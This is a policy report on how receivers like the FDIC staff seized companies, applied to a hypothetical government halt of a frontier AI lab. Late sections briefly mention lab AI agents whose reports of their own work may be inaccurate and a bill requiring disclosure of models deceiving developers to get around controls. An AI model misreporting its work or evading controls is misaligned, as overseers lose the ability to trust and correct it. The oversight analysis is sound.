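# Replacing executives, keeping key staff and finding expertise when the state takes over a company, and what this would mean for an AI lab

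## What a receiver takes over, and why staff decide what it can do

A receiver is a person or agency that the law puts in control of a company's assets, usually to sell or close the company. A conservator gets similar control of a troubled company but tries to preserve it. Governments use both mainly in finance, where a firm that suddenly stops operating can hurt many people outside it. "Custodian" is a useful general word for any official in charge of a seized company. A custodian arrives with broad legal powers but few staff, while the company's many existing employees know how it works and did not choose their new boss.

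The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has the most practice of any body in the United States. It insures bank deposits and acts as receiver when an insured bank fails, selling what the bank owned and paying the creditors. It dealt with 489 failed institutions between 2008 and 2013, according to its *Resolutions Handbook* (2019). The FDIC has rarely acted as a conservator, whose job is to run the institution until it is sound again. The best-known American conservatorships are those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge companies that buy and guarantee home loans. A different agency took them over in 2008.

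Selling a large bank takes longer than a weekend, so receivers can use a bridge company, a temporary company that carries on the failed firm's business. When the firm is a bank, this is called a bridge bank. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2023), the FDIC has had the power to create bridge banks since 1987, and their purpose is to keep operations going while the agency looks for a buyer. The U.S. Code provides for a similar "bridge financial company" when the failed firm is a large financial company of another kind.

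### What passes to the receiver, and what does not

A receiver takes over a company's powers automatically, without anyone having to resign or sign anything over. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities*, the statute for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the agency acting as receiver "immediately" succeeds to all the rights and powers of the company and of any stockholder, officer or director. It can then do whatever the board and the chief executive could have done the day before. The FDIC's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* has nearly the same wording for banks, and so does the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on failing financial companies.

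It can also do things they could not. According to the FDIC's handbook, the receiver can cancel burdensome contracts, generally within 180 days, and transfer assets without the consent of the other parties to a contract. No other federal or state agency may direct the receiver's work, and courts can review its decisions only in narrow circumstances.

All those powers let the receiver decide and instruct, but they don't give it the ability to do the work, so it still needs people to run the payments system. Congress plainly knew this, because both the Fannie Mae statute and Dodd-Frank let the receiver hire help by contract for any of its functions. The FDIC also depends on help when it closes a bank. Its staff first take custody of the premises and records, then work with the failed bank's employees to bring the accounts up to the closing date.

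Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology start-ups, is the best-documented recent case of what happens when those employees hesitate. *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Regional Bank Failures of 2023* (Gruenberg, 2024), a speech by the FDIC's then chairman, reports that the bank had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion and were due to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. On Friday 10 March the state authority closed the bank and appointed the FDIC as receiver. The bank and its subsidiaries had more than 8,500 employees, who got a letter that day. *SVB's New Owner, the FDIC, Gives Workers 45 Days of Employment* (Bloomberg Law, 2023) reports that the letter offered them 45 days of work, after which they would lose their jobs. Over the weekend the FDIC changed its plan and set up a bridge bank headed by an outside executive,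 Tim Mayopoulos.

Mayopoulos described the next two weeks to an FDIC advisory committee that December (transcript in FDIC, 2023). Because the bridge bank was a new legal entity, the insurance that protected the old bank's executives against personal lawsuits had lapsed. FDIC staff doubted that the executives needed any, since they were only following the FDIC's instructions. The executives disagreed and, by his account, would not carry out the instructions without it. Their concern was reasonable, because the bank's parent company, which was outside the receivership, had filed for bankruptcy, and the FDIC was telling the bank not to send it money. An executive who obeyed could have been drawn into the dispute over that money.

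So the FDIC held all the powers those executives had held, but it still needed to persuade them. Legal succession didn't always secure cooperation from outsiders either. Some other banks declined to treat the bridge bank as the old bank's successor and insisted on new contracts, and some payroll companies would not work with it until the FDIC stepped in.

### Removing people, keeping people and knowing enough

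A custodian has three staffing tasks. First, it must remove some of the people in charge, either because they caused the trouble (a ground for mandatory dismissal under Dodd-Frank) or because they would work against the new orders. Second, it must retain key staff, meaning employees of any rank whose departure would stop a function it needs. Third, it must supply its own expertise so that it can judge what those employees tell it.

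Key staff are hard to identify from outside. An organisation chart shows who reports to whom, but it is a poor guide to who can restart a failed system. US rules therefore require large banks to submit a list of key employees in advance. Hill (2023), then the FDIC's vice chairman, called knowing whom to talk to "critical when a bank fails", though he thought direct work with a bank was sometimes more useful than its written plans.

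According to the FDIC's handbook, so many American national banks failed between 1921 and 1932 that experienced receivers ran short. People complained that officials handed out the appointments as political favours, and that the appointees prolonged the work to increase their commissions. Closing a failed national bank took about six years on average. Congress responded in 1933 by giving the job to a permanent agency.

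These tasks conflict. At Silicon Valley Bank, the FDIC dismissed the chief executive and the chief financial officer but kept the other senior executives. Mayopoulos thought this was prudent and said he could not have opened the bridge bank without them. He feared an operational failure on top of the financial one, such as a data breach, a large fraud, or payments that did not go through. But another FDIC official told the same meeting that the bank "was not very well managed" and had gone about eight months without a chief risk officer. The FDIC was therefore relying on executives it had some reason to blame.

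Most employees got retention plans, but the executive committee did not. Dave Kiddney, the FDIC official in charge of operational readiness, acknowledged the difficulty. A receiver has to decide within days whom to pay to stay, but finding out who was at fault takes much longer. The FDIC held that any pay for the executives should come from whoever bought the bank. The executives could guess that a buyer would probably not want them. Most of their personal wealth had been in the bank's shares, which were now worthless, but they kept working, out of what Mayopoulos called professionalism. The arrangement lasted two weeks, and he doubted that it could have lasted much longer. By then, competitors were already hiring key staff away.

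Mayopoulos was defending his own record and, as an operator, had an interest in better terms for executives. But he criticised the FDIC in its presence, and Kiddney confirmed the main fact, that the top team had no retention plan.

The case is weaker evidence that dismissing a leader also drives out the people who followed that leader. Mayopoulos blamed the departures on lost shares, uncertain careers and rival offers, and did not mention the two dismissals. The danger is probably greater where employees joined because of a particular founder or mission. Keeping everyone is also risky, because the people who set the old direction go on making the daily choices, and the custodian relies mainly on them to learn whether its orders are being followed. A custodian with little expertise of its own has to keep more people, because it cannot tell whom it can spare, and it is less able to notice when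 they mislead it.

### When the company is an AI lab

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its main product is a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are stored as a computer file, so anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Making and running models takes compute, the specialised chips and data centres that do the calculations. A few large cloud companies own much of this compute, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an overview from mid-2026, suggests that labs, cloud companies and governments may end up sharing control over the release of models. A custodian could therefore take over a lab without taking over the machines it uses. Given what happened at Silicon Valley Bank, the custodian should not assume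 that their owner will cooperate at once.

No frontier lab appears to have gone through a receivership, so any account of one relies on comparison with other companies. The existing statutes would not apply to a lab, because they cover banks, housing-finance companies and other financial firms. Their grounds for a takeover are also mostly financial, such as debts larger than assets. A government that wanted to seize a lab because its research was dangerous would probably need a new law.

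It would also need to rethink why it keeps staff. A bank's receiver keeps people to preserve the bank's value until a sale. Silicon Valley Bridge Bank counted as a success because it held the business together for two weeks and then found a buyer for most of it. If a banker leaves for a rival before the sale, the receiver gets a lower price, but it isn't concerned with where the banker works afterwards.

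Suppose the custodian is ordered to halt the lab, which means stopping it from developing more capable models and safely closing down or locking away what exists. Retaining staff then has two aims. The first is to close safely, which requires people who can shut down training without damage, account for every copy of the weights, and look after models that customers still depend on. The second is to prevent former staff from recreating the halted work at another company or in another country. This second aim mostly concerns people for whom the custodian has no work. A bank's receiver could let such people go, but this custodian has to care where they go, because they know how to build the next model.

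Two practices from banking would do harm here. The first is managing the assets to maximise their value, which Dodd-Frank requires of a receiver. For a lab, the highest bidder would quite likely be a competitor that wanted the weights and the research team, and selling to it would defeat the halt. The second is Mayopoulos's advice, for a longer bridge bank, to show key employees a credible path to recovery so that staying serves their own interests. In a halt there is no recovery to offer, at least not of the work that most researchers joined to do. The receiver would have to rely on money, legal restraint and perhaps the agreement of staff who think the halt is right.

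The usual worry about state control of labs is that it would slow them down. The Cairo Review notes that a nationalised lab in China could fall behind if it lost its best researchers, even with privileged access to state computers. This gives a government that wants faster progress a reason to leave the labs alone. A government that wants a halt would be trying to slow the lab, but the researchers who leave may continue the work elsewhere.

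### The argument over state control in 2026

Such a seizure is still hypothetical, but state control of AI companies became a common topic in American politics in 2026. Early that year, the US Department of War and Anthropic clashed over military uses of Anthropic's model, Claude. According to The Cairo Review, the company accepted lawful national-security work except for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department reportedly objected, and the dispute turned to who sets the limits.

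By June the discussion had moved to ownership. President Trump told reporters that he wanted to give the public "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). The government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for doing the same with AI labs. A smaller offer came from the industry in July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*.

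Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the biggest AI companies, according to his office's release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. An independent commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful. The American Action Forum, a think tank, adds that the president would appoint the commission's seven members, the Senate would confirm them, and the commission would name directors to each company's board.

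Opinion outside government ranged widely. The R Street Institute opposed government control altogether in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The journalist Spencer Ackerman wanted outright public ownership, and in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) he called AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. In November, Wu (2026) wrote in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* that Washington had decided it wanted to own a piece of AI.

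The state could own part of a lab without running it. A 5% stake would leave the present managers in place. The Sanders commission would have much more power, since half the votes and some board seats might well be enough to replace a chief executive. But the commission would still need to find a replacement and people to work for that person.

According to the Cairo Review, the United States does not appear close to formal nationalisation, which is likely to remain an option for a crisis. A crisis would leave very little time to find the people needed. At Silicon Valley Bank, Kiddney said, steps that should ideally have taken weeks took hours, and the FDIC had already been planning for bridge banks.

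## The receiver's own people: standing staff, rosters and hired operators

A custodian has to find most of its people before the takeover, because the takeover leaves little time to look. The FDIC became Silicon Valley Bank's receiver one day after learning that the bank might fail. It had two days' notice for Signature Bank, a New York lender that failed two days later.

People who can run a seized company, or judge how others run it, come from four places, and the FDIC uses all of them. The custodian can employ standing resolution staff, permanent employees who prepare for takeovers and carry them out. It can keep a roster of outside executives it has vetted in advance. It can engage a hired operator, an outside firm or executive that runs the company on its behalf. Or it can rely on the people who already work there.

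| Source | Cost | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing staff | Salaries every year, including years without a failure | Immediate, if there are enough of them | Hard to keep at full strength in quiet years |
| Roster of executives | Little until the custodian calls on them | Days | They know the industry but not the company |
| Hired operator | High fees, often agreed in a hurry | Days with an agreement in place, longer without one | The custodian must supervise work it could not do itself |
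| The company's own employees | The existing payroll, plus any pay for staying | Immediate | Some may be to blame, and any of them may mislead |

### Two divisions that had not rehearsed together

Two divisions of the FDIC handle bank failures, depending on the size of the bank. The Division of Resolutions and Receiverships (the "receiverships division") deals with banks of up to $100 billion in assets. It also manages whatever remains after a failure of any size, such as unsold loans. The Division of Complex Institution Supervision and Resolution (the "large-bank division"), created in 2019, plans for the failure of bigger banks and leads the response when one fails. It would do the same for the giant financial companies that Dodd-Frank covers. It also monitors many of these firms while they are healthy, so its staff should know something about a bank before they have to take it over.

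A large failure needs both divisions, and in 2023 they were not ready to work as one. *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), an evaluation by the FDIC's independent Office of Inspector General, concluded that the agency's readiness for such failures was "not sufficiently mature" before the spring of 2023. The large-bank division had written a framework for taking over a large regional bank, but staff in the receiverships division were generally unfamiliar with it and fell back on their own procedures for smaller banks. Silicon Valley Bank had filed a plan for its own failure in December 2022, but the receiverships division first got access to it on 9 March 2023, the day before the bank closed. The division's officials said the late access had limited what they knew about the bank's personnel, technology and operations.

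The large-bank division had held some exercises of its own. One, in November 2022, concerned Signature Bank, but it was a staff discussion of three questions, not a simulation. The division had also drafted a proposal for a full rehearsal of a bridge bank, but the two divisions had not held one before they had to set up two real bridge banks.

The FDIC also did not know how many staff and contractors it would need for a large failure, and had never completed an agency-wide analysis to find out. Draft estimates from 2022, which covered some functions, showed a shortfall of 66 people, including 26 in external communications and 23 in operational continuity (keeping a bank's systems and services going). The guide for handling creditors' and depositors' claims said only that the numbers would probably be large.

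The FDIC also had trouble filling the positions it had authorised. Between 2019 and 2023 the large-bank division's authorised positions rose from 275 to 369, but its staff rose only from 243 to 285, so the gap grew from 32 people to 84. In the branch that prepares for failures and leads the response, 28 of 97 positions were vacant at the end of February 2023, less than two weeks before Silicon Valley Bank closed. The FDIC had approved 13 of those positions only in December, so it had had little time to fill them. The agency then aimed to halve the division's vacancies during 2023, but missed that goal because people kept leaving.

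The FDIC also planned for far more warning than it got. Its model timeline allowed up to 90 days for the last stage before a failure, when staff prepare the bridge bank's documents and the receivership. In the three large failures of 2023, it had one, two and four days. The large-bank division had expected to hire outsiders as directors of the bridge banks but had no time to find them, so FDIC officials filled in. Some of these officials said afterwards that training for the role would have helped. An online course had existed since 2018, but they had no reason to take it because nobody had picked them for the job in advance.

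The FDIC's managers replied that their existing framework had let them act swiftly, and the fact that all three banks found buyers within about two weeks of closing gives them some support. The inspector general measured the agency against its own written standards for crisis planning, and that comparison can't show that better preparation would have reduced the losses. The harm that the evaluation does document is overtime, strained relations between the divisions, and duplicated data requests that confused the failed banks' employees.

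But the FDIC's specialists had identified 15 significant gaps in the technology they would need for a large failure, including that their methods for securing a failed bank's computer systems would not scale up. The agency had not closed these gaps by March 2023, and officials said they had made up for some of them by using the failed banks' own systems and staff. So a receiver with 90 years of practice, in an industry that it supervises every day, still depended on the staff of the banks it had just taken over.

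### The cuts of 2025

The FDIC set out to hire more people after the 2023 bank failures, but in 2025 its staff shrank as part of a wider reduction of the federal workforce. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026) reports that the agency went from over 6,300 employees to just over 5,000 by 1 January 2026. Of those who left, 593 accepted a government-wide offer of deferred resignation, 289 took early retirement or a payment to leave, and 481 left for other reasons, mostly ordinary turnover.

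The receiverships division lost 22% of its staff, and 28% of those who remained could retire in 2026. The large-bank division lost over 20%, with significant losses in the branch that had been understaffed in 2023. The divisions that provide lawyers, contracting officers and computer specialists during a failure also shrank. A presidential directive limited hiring to one new employee for every four departures.

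The agency probably lost more than the headcount shows. Early-retirement offers appeal most to long-serving staff, who are most likely to have worked through the hundreds of bank failures after 2008. Replacing them would be slow, because the FDIC takes three years to train a new bank examiner.

The latest figure suggests the fall had at least paused by spring. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026), which covers the six months to the end of March, puts the workforce at about 5,137.

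The FDIC has tried to make up for some of the shortage with a programme called the Large Bank Ready Reserve, described in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (Hill, 2025). It trains staff from across the agency in various parts of a takeover, so that the two resolution divisions can call on them when a large bank fails or many small ones do. The reserve costs little because its members do other useful work in the meantime. It also addresses the problem of the untrained directors, at least if the FDIC chooses people for particular roles. However, it draws on the same agency that has just lost a fifth of its people, and training can't replace the experience of closing a bank.

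Hill also wants the FDIC to need fewer people. A new computer model compares bids for a failed bank in hours, where the old one often took days. He wants to sell large banks over a single weekend whenever possible, because running a bridge bank is costly and the business loses value every day. That would spare the FDIC most of the staffing problem. A custodian halting an AI lab could not avoid the problem through a quick sale.

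Standing staff are generally hard to defend politically because they are most valuable on a few days that nobody can predict and look like an expense in the years between. The FDIC at least has small banks to practise on, and it was managing 44 receiverships at the end of 2025. A team whose only job was to take over AI labs might wait years for its first case, or never have one. It would have trouble keeping good engineers interested and defending its budget.

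### The roster, and why most of the company stays

For the very largest banks, the FDIC plans to recruit managers rather than supply them itself. The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) explains how it would take over an American bank of global importance, which no one has yet had to do. The agency keeps a roster of qualified, vetted people who could serve as directors or senior officers. As a failure approached, it would review the roster again and pick those whose experience best fitted the company and market conditions. It would also ask other US authorities for suggestions, and the candidates would need approval from regulators in any country whose rules require it.

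A roster costs little to maintain and can fill posts quickly. In 2023 the FDIC's executive-search programme placed chief executives at both bridge banks within days, including Mayopoulos at Silicon Valley Bank, and the agency's large-bank division counted this among its successes. But a roster supplies only a few people at the top, who understand banking in general and must learn from the existing staff how the particular bank works.

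The plan therefore keeps nearly everyone else. The old board and the officers responsible for the failure would lose their positions. The FDIC would appoint a new chief executive and perhaps other top officers, and would expect to retain "the vast majority of other managers and employees", provided they were not to blame.

The legal structure of the plan makes this easier. In a large banking group, a parent company owns the subsidiaries that do most of the work. The FDIC would put only the parent into receivership and move its assets, including the subsidiaries, to a bridge company. The traders, programmers and payment clerks would go on working for the same employer, largely unaffected by the receivership. The FDIC wants to keep staff in place because key employees have relationships with customers and expert knowledge of operations, products and systems. It also has no realistic alternative,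 because an agency of 5,000 people could not staff a bank with a hundred thousand employees or more.

The FDIC would keep the power to approve the restructuring plan, the funding plan, the appointment and removal of directors and the most senior officers, and key contracts such as the one for the independent auditor. The new board and chief executive would run the business from day to day and would hire and fire everyone else. They would also have to work out why the company failed.

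This arrangement would suit an AI lab less well. If a custodian had orders to halt the research, replacing the chief executive but leaving the research managers to run the lab day to day would put those managers in charge of halting their own work. A roster of AI executives would also be hard to compile. Most people with the right experience have worked at one of a few labs, many presumably hold shares in one, and their knowledge goes out of date much faster than knowledge of banking does.

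### Hired help

The FDIC also buys expertise. Its plan for the largest banks assigns contractors to find directors and executives, manage claims, advise on sales and valuations, plan communications, and run payroll and benefits. The FDIC's list of receivership contractors includes two large consultancies, Deloitte and Guidehouse.

To save time, the FDIC signs standing agreements with firms before any bank fails. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC's Procurement of Resolution and Receivership Services* (2025) describes how it used them when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023. The FDIC had made agreements with six firms for financial advice two years earlier, and it used one of these to award a $32 million contract for help resolving the two banks and marketing them to buyers. Emergency rules let it skip competitive bidding and accept oral price quotes, as long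 as it completed the paperwork afterward.

The auditors thought this had left the FDIC exposed because six firms were too few for a wider crisis, especially as a firm may have to decline work if it already advises the failed bank or a bidder. The agreements did not fix prices in advance, so the agency had to negotiate them when it had the least bargaining power. Its staff also did not follow some existing emergency procedures, which made it harder to oversee the contractors. The FDIC Office of Inspector General recommended that the agency regularly check whether it has enough contractors available, and still lists that recommendation as unimplemented.

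In one of their ten recommendations, the auditors asked the FDIC to review the work of four people who were not US citizens and the information those people had used. A lapse in vetting contractors might expose customers' data at a bank, but at a frontier lab it might expose the model weights, and nobody can take back weights once they are copied. A custodian that hires helpers over a weekend under relaxed rules could cause the leak that the government seized the lab to prevent.

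The FDIC hires outsiders to supplement its own expertise. Other governments have seized companies in industries they knew little about and have had to rely much more on hired operators.

During the Second World War the US government seized private factories and other businesses, often because a labour dispute threatened production, and gave many of them to the Army to run. There were enough of these cases to fill a long official history, Ohly's *Industrialists in olive drab* (1999). *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman, 1959) discusses seizure as a way to enforce wartime labour rules and has a section on the labour problems that came with it. The Army had officers and legal authority but didn't know how to run most of these businesses. Where it could, it left the existing managers in place under an officer's supervision.

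That solution fails when the managers themselves resist. The S. A. Woods Machine Company, a Boston manufacturer, refused an order from the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime labour disputes, and the Army took over its plant in August 1942. In the usual account, the Army could not rely on the company's managers and brought in another manufacturer to run the plant. This was possible because many American firms knew how to run a machine shop and the government wanted the plant to produce more.

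Britain has a permanent version of the same idea. When a court winds up a company and no private insolvency practitioner takes the job, the Official Receiver, a civil servant, does it. Official Receivers deal with companies of every kind and can't be experts in all of them, so the Insolvency Act 1986 allows the court to appoint a special manager to run the business. When Carillion, a large construction and services company, collapsed in January 2018, the Official Receiver became liquidator and partners of the accountancy firm PwC became special managers. Carillion maintained hospitals, schools and prisons, so the government could not let the work stop.

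Accountants could take control of Carillion's cash and contracts within days because these are much alike in any company. They did not need to know how to maintain a prison, since Carillion's employees and subcontractors already knew how. A special manager of this kind replaces a company's top management but still depends on everyone below.

Neither model would work well for a frontier lab. PwC could freeze a lab's bank accounts and find out which data centres it rents, but it probably couldn't judge whether a research team had stopped work on a new model or only renamed the project. The Army's approach would mean hiring a company that can run a frontier lab, and the only companies with that experience are its rivals. A rival's engineers would see the lab's methods and perhaps its weights, and take that knowledge back to their employer when the contract ended. The custodian could instead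 turn to cloud companies, universities or retired lab staff. They know parts of the work, and most have less to gain from stealing the lab's secrets, though some cloud companies build frontier models themselves.

### Can the receiver tell when staff are misleading it?

A receiver should know enough to tell when the company's employees are misleading it. It doesn't need to be able to run the company without them, which hardly any receiver could do and the FDIC doesn't attempt. But if it can't tell when it is being misled, the employees will in effect decide which of its orders to carry out. Besides telling deliberate lies, people under a new boss leave things out, protect colleagues, or say a task is impossible when they just don't want to do it.

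Banking is a fairly easy industry in which to pass this test, because much of what a banker says about the bank can be checked with sources outside it. Deposits appear on customers' own statements, and borrowers can confirm their loans. The FDIC's plan for the largest banks also uses outside information. The agency would make its own estimate of the company's losses alongside the company's estimate, drawing on information from other supervisors.

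Even so, a receiver or regulator can miss a great deal. Pulaski Savings Bank in Chicago, which had a single branch and about $46 million in assets, failed in January 2025 because its main accounting system had left out at least $20.7 million of deposits, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General. Adding those deposits to the books wiped out the bank's capital. The FDIC expected to lose about $28.4 million, or 62% of the bank's assets.

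The FDIC examined Pulaski on schedule and had noted weaknesses in its management since 2017. In the most recent examinations it also tried to reduce the bank's dependence on key individuals. Whether or not anyone hid the deposits on purpose, the examiners had years of access and full legal authority, and they still seem to have missed the gap in the records until near the end. Comparing the bank's records with one another might not have revealed it, and asking depositors what they thought they had in their accounts would have had a better chance.

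Passing the test therefore seems to require a source of information that the staff do not control and people who can understand it. If there are no records, a second witness may be enough. In 2023 the two FDIC divisions annoyed failed-bank employees by sending them separate requests for the same data, which was inefficient. But a receiver that deliberately asked two employees the same question could easily check their answers against each other.

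A lab's engineers might tell a custodian that stopping a training run immediately would ruin the model. A competent outside engineer could check this in an afternoon, since training systems normally save copies of their progress at intervals. If the engineers said that no further copies of the weights existed, this would be much harder to verify, because the custodian would have to rule out every place where a copy might be. It would need records of who had opened and moved the files, preferably held by the cloud company and not only by the lab, and people who could read them and notice what was missing. Even complete records would not show a copy made before the logging began.

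For that purpose, a dozen engineers who had studied the lab's systems beforehand would probably be more useful than several hundred capable administrators. The custodian would have to recruit them before the takeover, because on the day nearly everyone else who understood those systems would be working for the lab or one of its competitors.

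## Which government bodies could oversee an AI lab

A custodian that has ordered an AI lab to halt must then check whether the lab has obeyed. It would have to find out whether training has stopped, where the copies of the weights are, which systems must keep running for customers, what the lab's own AI agents are doing, and whether the staff's explanations are true. This requires several kinds of expert. A systems engineer knows how large computer clusters run. A security specialist can trace who has opened, copied or moved a file. A frontier researcher has recently helped build one of the most capable models and knows how that work is done.

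| What the custodian must judge | Who can judge it | Evidence the lab's staff do not control |
|---|---|---|
| Whether training has stopped | Systems engineer, plus a frontier researcher for small or disguised work | Electricity use; the cloud company's records of chip use |
| Where the copies of the weights are | Security specialist | Storage and network logs held outside the lab |
| Which systems must keep running | Systems engineer | What customers report about their own dependence |
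| What the AI agents are doing | Security specialist and frontier researcher | Logs of the agents' actions, if an outsider keeps them |
| Whether staff explanations are true | Mostly a frontier researcher | A second expert; separate interviews with several employees |

Checking whether a lab is training models can be hard. A systems engineer can spot a large training run from its power use and network traffic, because it keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks. But labs also improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever scored well. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which looks a lot like answering customers. An engineer might see busy chips and accept that the lab was serving its users, while a researcher would ask where the outputs went and whether the weights had changed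 since last week. Some valuable research also consists of small experiments that barely affect power use.

AI agents are programs built on models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Labs use them to write code and run experiments, so sending the human researchers home would not necessarily stop the research. A security specialist could list the agents' accounts and shut them down. But some agents may be keeping the customer service running, so someone has to decide which ones to leave on and whether their reports of their own work are accurate. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers to report cases where a model deceives them to get around controls and so raises the risk of catastrophe.

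Most of this work doesn't need a frontier researcher. Good systems engineers and security specialists work at cloud companies, banks and intelligence agencies, so a government could probably assemble a team of them. Frontier researchers are scarce, and nearly all of them work for the lab or its competitors.

### The candidates

Four parts of government come up most often as possible overseers: the US center that tests AI models, its British counterpart, the European Union's AI Office, and the US Energy Department's laboratories working with the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret government networks. The budget figures below for the two testing bodies come from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. The British and European staff numbers are the bodies' own figures from 2025, so both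 may have grown since.

| Body | Size | Pay | Power over a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| US center (CAISSI) | $10 million a year | Civil-service limit, normally just under $200,000 | None of its own; labs cooperate voluntarily |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year; over 100 technical staff | Up to about £145,000 in 2025 job adverts | None by statute |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff | EU pay scales | Can demand information, evaluate models, impose fines and order a model off the EU market |
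| US Energy Department laboratories | Tens of thousands of staff, few of whom have built frontier models | Mostly contractors' pay, which can exceed the civil-service limit | None over private labs |
| NSA | Secret | Roughly civil-service levels | No general power to direct a US company |

On paper, the US Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the obvious choice, since several bills in Congress would give it more to do. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and many documents still use that name. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people for a year and leaves nothing for computing. The FDIC's large-bank division alone had about seven times as many people in 2023.

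The center has also lost two directors this year. The government hired the first in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director. Other staff have left too. The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Its remaining senior people may be moving as well. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an account by the news site The Information that three of them will report to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. The Associated Press has a similar account, which describes an informal request to report to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials. A White House official blamed poor coordination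 with the Commerce Department. Critics of the move fear that political appointees could alter or mute the center's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it money and attention. Both could happen, but the critics' worry matters more for a custodian. An overseer should be able to contradict a president, who would have reasons to announce that a halt was working after ordering it, or that it was no longer needed after tiring of it.

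The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in October, now sits above the center. It is led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and its members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). They could order agencies to cooperate, which would be valuable in a seizure, but they would need someone else to read the training logs.

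Britain's AI Security Institute is the strongest candidate on research. Its early technical leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it pays technical staff an allowance on top of ordinary civil-service salaries. It also studies AI control, meaning ways to keep AI agents from doing harm even if the agents are trying to cause it, which is directly relevant to what a custodian would need to know about a lab's agents. Its weakness is that it relies on labs agreeing to show it their models and has no power over an American company that declines. A US custodian could ask to borrow its staff, but letting foreign officials examine an American model's weights would need a great deal of trust, even between these two governments.

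The EU AI Office is nearly the opposite. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission, acting through the office, demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through outside experts, and seek access to source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to models on the European market, so the Commission could order a dangerous model off that market but could not send inspectors to stop a training run in Texas. The office's staff also have to cover much more than frontier safety, and it hires many technical specialists on ordinary EU contracts that few frontier researchers would consider.

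The Energy Department's laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have large supercomputers, staff who keep them running, and long experience guarding nuclear weapons secrets, all of which the testing bodies lack. Contractors run nearly all the labs, so their scientists are not civil servants and can earn more. The department's nuclear security agency has also worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test whether the company's models reveal dangerous nuclear information. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the department evaluate advanced AI and send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight within 360 days. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an approving analysis by a research group that wants superintelligence prevented, notes that the department could consider nationalisation as one option.

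The NSA would be best at finding copies of the weights. It employs some of the world's best specialists in breaking into networks and detecting intrusions, and it set up an AI Security Center in 2023. But its main job is to spy on foreigners, so using it at a domestic company would be legally difficult, and many Americans would object to its reading the company's internal messages. A new law could let the agency lend specialists to a custodian without running the operation itself.

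Together, these bodies could cover most of the list. Systems engineers could come from the laboratories, security specialists from the NSA, and a few people close to frontier research from the two testing bodies. The US agencies have some practice working together. In late 2024 the center's predecessor began chairing a task force on AI and national security that included the Energy Department, ten of its laboratories and the NSA. But a task force for testing models can meet once a month, while a custodian needs a team that is in the building on the first day and takes orders from one person.

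California, where several frontier labs are based, has a smaller role. Its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly handles fires and earthquakes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. A custodian could use the incident reports to decide where to look first, but the office would need new staff to judge whether the reports were complete.

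### Testing a model and supervising a lab

Governments already test finished models. The US center evaluates the abilities and safety of advanced models and has a part in the Trump administration's framework for testing them before release, Reuters reported. The Associated Press report compares AI testing with the work of the federal road-safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. Such testing has little in common with supervising a halted lab. A crash test shows how a car protects its driver, but not whether the factory has stopped making cars. Model testers have the model in front of them, can decide in advance what to measure, and can repeat a test if something goes wrong. A custodian would be looking for activity that might not exist, in systems that other people built, with help from employees who may want the halt to fail. If it found no hidden training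 run, it would not know whether there was none or whether it had looked in the wrong place.

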